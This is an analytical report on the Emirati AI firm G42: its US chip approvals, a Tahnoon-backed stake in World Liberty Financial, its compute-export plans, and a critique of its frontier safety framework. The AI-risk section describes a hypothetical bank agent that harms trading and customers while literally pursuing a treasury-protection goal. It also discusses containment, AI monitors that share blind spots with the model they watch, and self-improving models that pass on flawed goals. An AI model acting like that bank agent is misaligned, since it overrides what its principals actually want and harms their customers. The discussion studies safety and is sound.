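The Senate Banking Democrats object that G42 is in "a unique position to define standards" that would suit its future chip purchases. G42 wants that role, and offers the framework as a blueprint for other countries in Pax Silica, a State Department programme to secure the AI supply chain. G42's authorship is not much of a problem by itself, because companies often design their own compliance systems and whoever runs a data centre knows best what it can measure. It would become a problem if Washington adopted the design without adding safeguards that a buyer has little reason to volunteer, such as surprise inspections or raw records that go to the regulator before G42 can edit them.

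### World Liberty Financial

While G42 was seeking these approvals, its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, became a business partner of the American president's family. Donald Trump and his sons launched the cryptocurrency company World Liberty Financial in September 2024. Steve Witkoff, soon to be Trump's special envoy to the Middle East, co-founded it with two of his sons. On 16 January 2025, four days before the inauguration, Aryam Investment 1, a company backed by Tahnoon, agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for a reported $500 million. The Trump family's companies reportedly received at least $187 million up front and the Witkoff family at least $31 million. The Wall Street Journal revealed the sale a year later.

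Eric Trump signed the deal, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Confirms He Co-Owns Crypto Firm but Says 'I Know Nothing'* (2026). Bloomberg Government, in *Trump Denies Knowledge of $500 Million Abu Dhabi Crypto Stake* (2026), refers to the other side as "emissaries" of the sheikh. The Senate Banking Democrats write that Xiao and Martin Edelman, G42's general counsel, became directors after the investment, and that another G42 executive, Fiacc Larkin, became World Liberty's chief strategic adviser while keeping his job at G42. They do not list Xiao as a signatory or say whether he was still a director when they published, and it is unclear whether he is one today.

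The Democrats' report, *American National Security for Sale*, was written by the committee's minority staff and relies mainly on press articles and official announcements. It lists at least ten Trump administration decisions that helped the Emirates after the purchase. Several directly concern G42. A Treasury-led committee cleared its investment in the chip company Cerebras in March 2025, and the preliminary chip agreement and the November licence followed. The list also includes ending a Biden-era rule that would have capped Emirati chip imports.

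The report concludes that these events "raise the possibility" of a "pay to play" scheme. It contains no message, witness or document showing that anyone exchanged a decision for the investment, and the order of events cannot establish whether anyone did. Humain, a Saudi company, received the same chip approval as G42 on the same day, but it does not appear in the staff's account of the World Liberty deal. The Biden administration had also helped to arrange Microsoft's investment in G42, so American interest in the group is older than the sheikh's stake. But Biden's officials were much more cautious about large chip sales, and the staff are right to ask why the policy changed.

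The staff carelessly write that Xiao "previously ran a social media app" that American intelligence called a spying tool. The app is ToTok, but the New York Times article they cite said that he ran Pax AI, the company that reportedly held the app's data.

World Liberty and the White House deny any conflict of interest, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026). Trump told reporters in February 2026, "I don't know about it," and said that his sons were handling the business. In November he confirmed that he co-owns the company but again said he knew nothing about its Emirati investors. If he did not know, the stake could hardly have influenced his own decisions in 2025. That defence is weaker for the July 2026 rule, because reporters had asked him about the stake in the Oval Office by then. The Senate report includes no response from G42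 or Xiao.

If the reported payments are correct, a foreign security official paid the president's family a large sum while a company the official chaired needed decisions from the president's government. That would be a conflict of interest even if every decision was sound, so the denial of any conflict is hard to accept. The public evidence does not show whether the money changed a decision. The dispute continues. The July rule also promised to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investor that had used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to testify about it, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report.

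### From exporting energy to exporting computing

Xiao plans to use the chips to turn Emirati electricity into computing and sell it abroad. He presented part of this plan at Davos in January 2026, on a panel with David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. According to G42's press release, which paraphrases both men, Sacks stressed the value of partners that can supply gigawatts of power and use American technology. Xiao said the Emirates could serve billions of people from Abu Dhabi with very little delay, and that spreading American AI abroad would help the United States keep its lead. In October, he told an Emirati audience at the Dubai AI Festival that the country could reinvent itself as an exporter of intelligence rather than energy, Abigael reported.

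He gave the fullest version at GITEX in December, as the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) reported. Xiao said that a few countries and companies build the most advanced models, but that how widely people use them depends on data centres, networks and local know-how. He considers inference, the running of finished models, a more important use of data centres than training. He argued that even if all training stopped, the world would have too little computing power to run existing models. G42 had estimated how much computing each sector of the Emirati economy would need to become more productive, and concluded that the country must build more. It is also planning networks that reach India.

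This is a sensible position for a company that does not make the leading models. It also means much of the exported "intelligence" would be American. If the May 2025 terms hold, about four fifths of the imported chips would go to American companies, which would sell their own services from Abu Dhabi. G42 would earn money from building and hosting, and from its own fifth of the chips.

Electricity would be a small part of the cost of Stargate UAE, though Xiao expects the cost of intelligence to "ultimately equal the cost of energy", which would favour a country with cheap power. A one-gigawatt cluster running all year uses about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost some $440 million at an assumed five cents each. Stargate UAE's $30 billion, spread over five years, comes to $6 billion a year. Electricity would then be about 7% of the total, and halving its price would save less than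 4%. For now the Emirates' main advantage is that they can supply a great deal of power in one place, but that supply is limited. At full size the campus could use power equal to as much as a quarter of the country's current demand, as Zanon reported in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

Xiao estimates that the Emirates can serve nearly half of Africa with a response time under 100 milliseconds and more than half of Europe in under 60, and can reach Singapore in under 50. The Singapore figure is possible only for a one-way trip. Singapore is about 5,900 km from Abu Dhabi, and light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km a second, so a signal needs at least 30 milliseconds to get there and 59 for the round trip, excluding computing time.

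The Singapore figure of 50 milliseconds can only be a one-way time. That is plausible, since a signal can travel 10,000 km of cable in 50 milliseconds, which leaves room for the cable's detours. Al Bayan's wording fits this reading, as it uses "response time" for Africa but only "reaching" for Singapore. If it is right, Xiao's list mixes two measures and makes Singapore look closer than Europe. The round trip that a customer waits for takes at least 59 milliseconds and probably closer to 100. The difference matters little for a chatbot that takes several seconds to write a reply, but it matters more for spoken conversation or for software agents that send hundreds of requests one after another.

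He has also said that the infrastructure could reach about four billion people. EconoTimes attributes this figure to The National, which did not explain how it was calculated. It may come from the Commerce Department's statement that nearly half of humanity lives within 3,200 km of the Emirates, though people within that range would not necessarily become customers. G42 names no foreign buyers and forecasts no export revenue in its description of the campus.

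Most of the foreign deals G42 has announced follow a different model, in which it helps build computers in the customer's own country. In May 2026 it agreed a commercial framework for a supercomputer with India, according to G42's list of announcements, and in February it signed an agreement with a Vietnamese consortium, backed by a $1 billion commitment, for AI and cloud infrastructure in Vietnam. For governments willing to use machines abroad, G42 launched a scheme in January called Digital Embassies, under which they would keep "full legal authority and control" over their data and systems wherever the hardware is. G42 will have to reconcile this with its promise to let Washington continuously see how its American chips are used, because a foreign ministry thinking of moving its work to Abu Dhabi would reasonably ask how much of that work American officials could see.

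Since 19 November 2026 American rules have also limited who can buy computing. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security restricts chip exports to foreign data centres that sell large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), notes that the rule also covers firms whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries. Data centres must investigate who owns their customers. The rule addresses the old worry that G42 could rent American chips to Chinese users without moving the chips. It could also help the export plan a little. Most non-American companies now need a licence to bring such chips into Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia or Thailand, so customers there may find it easier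 to rent computing in Abu Dhabi.

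## What Xiao says about AI risk and what G42 has committed to

Much of the computing that Xiao wants to export would run AI agents, which answer questions and also take actions in a customer's systems. He gave his fullest known account of the dangers on 7 December 2026, at GITEX Global in Dubai.

Xiao named alignment and containment as two priorities for advanced models, according to the Arabic-language report in Al Bayan. Alignment means getting models to pursue what people value. He uses containment to mean limiting what a model has permission to do and supervising it. *GITEX Global 2026* (The Astana Times, 2026) quotes him in English calling for "better ways to manage and contain this very powerful form of intellect."

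He illustrated containment with a legend about Albert Einstein. A young scientist tells Einstein that he has invented a substance that dissolves everything it touches, and Einstein asks what he will keep it in. Unlike a solvent, which can be left in storage, an AI agent does nothing useful until someone connects it to files, payments or email, so containing it means deciding how much access to give it.

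### The bank example

Xiao asked the audience to imagine a bank that connects an advanced model to its systems. An employee then tells the model to do whatever it takes to protect the treasury department, which manages the bank's own cash and funding. Xiao said the model might damage trading, account management or customer service to achieve that goal.

Nobody in this story means any harm. The employee named one goal and left out everything else the bank cares about, and the model had enough access to carry out the instruction literally. For instance, withdrawals reduce a bank's cash, so a model that considered only the treasury's safety could delay them. It could also sell investments at a loss to raise money. A human treasurer would understand that the employee did not mean this, and a well-aligned model would also recognize it and act accordingly.

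Xiao concluded that agents need limited permissions and that companies need extra computing to supervise them. Limited permissions prevent the crudest failures. If the treasury's agent has no authority over customer accounts, it cannot freeze them, even if it decides that would help. But the bank cannot withhold every dangerous permission, because moving large sums is the treasury's job. A transfer that is routine one day could be ruinous the next, so someone has to review the individual transfer.

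People can check a few large payments, but not thousands of small steps an hour. Other AI models would have to do much of the checking, which takes computing power. A bank could reduce the computing power needed by having a small model screen everything and pass anything suspicious to a larger model or a person.

This conclusion follows from the example, although Xiao has a commercial interest in it because he sells computing. But more computing does not guarantee good supervision, because a supervising model may miss the same mistakes as the model it monitors, especially if both come from one developer.

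### Responsibility, deadlines and research

Xiao said that governments can encourage AI adoption, but that developers are responsible for building models people can manage. At the same summit, the Emirati AI minister, Omar Sultan Al Olama, described his government as "a hand on your back" that pushes companies to move faster, according to The Astana Times. Neither man described a regulator that would stop a developer from releasing an unmanageable model.

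In 2023 Xiao had said that a vendor loses control once its products reach the customer. The two positions are compatible if developers are responsible for a model's design and customers for its use. But this division leaves out the data centre's owner, often G42, which can still cut off a customer's access.

Xiao expects that serious incidents in cybersecurity or biotechnology could push governments and companies to agree more quickly on a global framework for governing AI. He said that waiting until 2028 would be too late. *Gitex 2026* (Cabral, 2026) also reports that G42 warned of more cybersecurity incidents next year. The accounts of the talk do not include Xiao's reasons for choosing 2028 or the rules he wants.

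He also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which models develop their successors with growing independence. He said that as this gets closer, it becomes more important for researchers and engineers to set the models' goals and supervise their development and release. This oversight matters because a model with a slightly wrong goal can pass the error on to the next model it helps train, and people have fewer chances to notice it when they do less of the work themselves.

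According to Al Bayan, Xiao said in the talk that MBZUAI's model-building programme spends half its resources on aligning models with human values and half on making them more capable. Neither account of the talk includes a budget, staff count or breakdown of computing that would confirm this.

"Resources" could mean money, people or chips, and the split could be very different for each. "Alignment" is also ambiguous. Xiao told the same audience that the Emirates want open-source models that reflect a variety of cultures and values, and gave as an example a model that MBZUAI is training on data from around the world. Teaching a model about different cultures is worthwhile, but it would do little to stop the bank's agent from blocking withdrawals. If the university counts both kinds of work as alignment, the share that goes to preventing such failures could be much smaller than half.

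### Containment when anyone can download the model

In July 2026 G42 joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group led by Nvidia. "Frontier open models are essential," Xiao said (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). Anyone can download an open model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves.

More than 40 technology companies launched the Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance to develop open-source tools for AI-powered cyber defence and to oppose calls for restricting open models (Chen, 2026, *Nvidia leads new Open Secure AI Alliance to build shared cybersecurity defenses*). Members include Microsoft, IBM and Dell (Sweezy, 2026, *NVIDIA Rallies Major Tech Giants For Open Secure AI Alliance*). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, did not join. Uko (2026), in *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led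 Open Secure AI Alliance*, connected the launch to a recent security breach by an OpenAI agent.

Whether open weights defeat containment depends on who runs the model. Xiao's bank could download an open model, run it on its own machines and apply the permissions and supervision he recommends. It might do this better than with a closed model, because it could inspect the weights and keep complete records. A criminal who downloads the same model has no reason to supervise it. The developer cannot monitor the criminal's use, filter requests or withdraw the model, and the criminal can train it further to remove much of its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

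Defenders of open models have a good answer to this in cybersecurity, which is that determined attackers will get capable models anyway, by stealing them, renting them under false names or using someone else's open release. A hospital or a small software project needs comparable tools to find its weaknesses before they do, and may not want to send a list of them to an outside company. With an open model, it can do this work itself, and no supplier can cut it off.

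This argument is strongest for abilities that attackers already have. It is weaker for the first model with a new dangerous ability, because attackers could use that ability before defenders have repaired anything. It is weaker still for biology, because a software company can patch millions of computers in a day, but there is no equivalent for people exposed to a new pathogen.

G42 also has a commercial interest in open models, because customers who run them need chips and data centres.

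### The Seoul commitments and G42's framework

G42 was one of sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, voluntarily promising to publish a policy for managing severe risks from advanced models. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), four more companies had since signed, and twelve in total had published a policy. The Technology Innovation Institute, another Abu Dhabi developer, had not published one.

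G42 published its Frontier AI Safety Framework on 6 February 2025 (Aletihad, *G42 publishes its Frontier AI Safety Framework*, 2025). G42 wrote it with help from METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, and SaferAI, a French organisation that works on AI risk management. This seems to be the current version, since G42 still offered it on its website in May 2026 and mentioned no revision.

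The most detailed public account of the framework comes from SaferAI's own researchers. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, quote it at length and score it alongside eleven others. It covers two risks, each with one capability threshold:

- **Biological threats.** A model reaches the threshold if it could enable someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, or could help to design new weapons with much greater potential for damage.
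- **Offensive cybersecurity.** A model reaches the threshold if it could automate powerful cyberattacks in a way that could cause critical damage.

G42 tests for these in two stages. It first runs public benchmarks, such as sets of biology questions and hacking exercises. If the results cannot rule out a dangerous ability, it studies the model more closely, for example by comparing its answers about biological weapons with those of experts or by having it attack secured targets in a safe environment. Testers are supposed to draw out the model's full ability through better prompts, further training and tools. For biology, G42 also plans to test models trained on DNA, proteins and chemicals. This is relevant to its business, which Xiao said at GITEX includes an investment in Isomorphic, a British company that uses AI to discover drugs.

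The framework does not specify a benchmark score that would count as dangerous. Under the framework, G42 presumes that its own model is below a threshold if it scores lower on the relevant benchmarks than another developer's model that has been found to be definitely below that threshold. This saves work on weak models, but it makes G42 depend on how well the other developer tested its model.

Each threshold triggers the same two requirements, Deployment Mitigation Level 2 and Security Mitigation Level 2. Deployment measures make it harder for users to misuse a model, while security measures protect its weights from theft. G42 must have both in place before a model reaches the threshold. If it cannot meet the deployment level, it must restrict the model's release. If it cannot meet the security level, it must pause further development.

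| Level | Aim of the deployment measures | Aim of the security measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No new safeguards against catastrophic misuse | No new safeguards; G42 may release the weights |
| 2 | A determined user cannot reliably get weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks | Malicious people or organisations are highly unlikely to obtain the weights |
| 3 | The model withstands sophisticated attempts at misuse | The weights withstand concerted, state-backed attempts at theft |
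| 4 | The model withstands concerted, state-backed attempts at misuse | Almost the same aim as level 3 |

At level 2, G42 would filter requests and answers in real time, review stored conversations later and release new models gradually, starting with trusted users. It would also restrict access to the weights by job and location. G42 has not yet chosen any measures for level 4, and no threshold triggers level 3 or 4. It promises to define a higher threshold once a model reaches one of the current ones. It would then be writing the stricter rule when it already has a powerful model that it may want to sell.

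These levels also limit what G42 can do with open models. If one of its models reached either threshold, G42 could not publish the weights without breaking its own rule that malicious actors should be highly unlikely to obtain them. Publishing the weights would also stop the filtering and reviewing from working, because they depend on G42 running the model. Xiao's support for frontier open models is therefore consistent with his company's policy only while those models stay below the thresholds, and they may soon reach the one for cyberattacks.

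The framework does not cover the kind of failure Xiao described at GITEX, in which the bank's employee is not a bad actor and the model neither builds a weapon nor attacks an outside target. G42 says it "may also add" thresholds for large-scale manipulation and for autonomous operation, meaning unsupervised decisions with critical consequences. It has no threshold for models that carry out AI research, although Xiao considers self-improvement important. Stelling and colleagues found no plan for assurance processes, meaning ways to show that a model with dangerous abilities will not cause harm. G42 scored 2% on that part. This weakness is common, since the median developer scored 6% on mitigating loss-of-control risks, but it is in the part of the framework closest to Xiao's first priority.

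### Who decides and who checks

A Frontier AI Governance Board oversees the framework. In its launch announcement, G42 named four members: Andrew Jackson, chief responsible AI officer; Adele O'Herlihy, head of responsible AI; Alexander Trafton, head of technology risk; and Martin Edelman, general counsel. The board reviews risk assessments and safety measures and investigates incidents. It also proposes changes to the framework, and G42's Executive Leadership Committee must approve them.

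All four members of the Governance Board are managers at G42, so the company's managers check one another. Stelling and colleagues gave the framework 90% for having a management risk committee but zero for oversight by the board of directors or any other body above management. They also gave partial credit for reporting risks to senior management and "the Board". That score looks too high, because the passage they quote refers to the Governance Board, not the directors.

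G42 scored 24% overall, third behind Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%) and above the median of 18%. It did best on governance, partly because it promises anonymous reporting for employees and annual external audits of its compliance. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the G42 framework it was scoring. Even if the scoring was fair, a company that took SaferAI's advice had an advantage on SaferAI's criteria. The researchers published their reasons and quotations, so readers can check the individual scores. But the study assesses only written commitments, so it cannot show whether G42 keeps them.

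G42 has published little that would help with that. It promised reports on its most advanced models at least every six months, but these go to the Governance Board and the Executive Leadership Committee. The public gets summaries of each new model's intended uses and benchmark results, and is supposed to get an annual transparency report. According to the timetable on G42's website, governance, attack testing and monitoring should all have been running by February 2026. G42 is not known to have published a transparency report, an external audit or the results of any test against its two thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of its models has reached either one.

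The external audits check compliance with the framework rather than whether a model is dangerous. G42 promises to consult outside experts about a model's dangers only "as deemed appropriate".

### Safe models and secure chips

G42 made most of its better-known assurances to satisfy Washington, and they concern suppliers and chips. When Xiao said in 2024 that the company had accepted constraints, he was talking about its break with Chinese suppliers. The Assurance Compute Framework would track where American chips are and who uses them. None of this makes a model safer, since an approved American customer could run Xiao's disastrous bank agent on licensed, fully tracked chips in Abu Dhabi, while a safe model could run on smuggled ones.

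Protecting model weights matters for both subjects. A Chinese agency that stole a powerful model from G42 would gain American or Emirati technology, and could also remove the model's safeguards. Good data-centre security helps against both dangers. But G42's safety framework is written for models it develops, while much of the computing planned for Abu Dhabi will run models from OpenAI and other American companies. Those models fall under their developers' policies.

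G42 also has a much stronger reason to keep its promises about chips than its Seoul commitments, because the Commerce Department can limit its chip supply, while the Seoul commitments carry no penalty. Some governments have begun to give such policies legal force, and Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks. It is unclear whether G42 trains models large enough for that law to apply.
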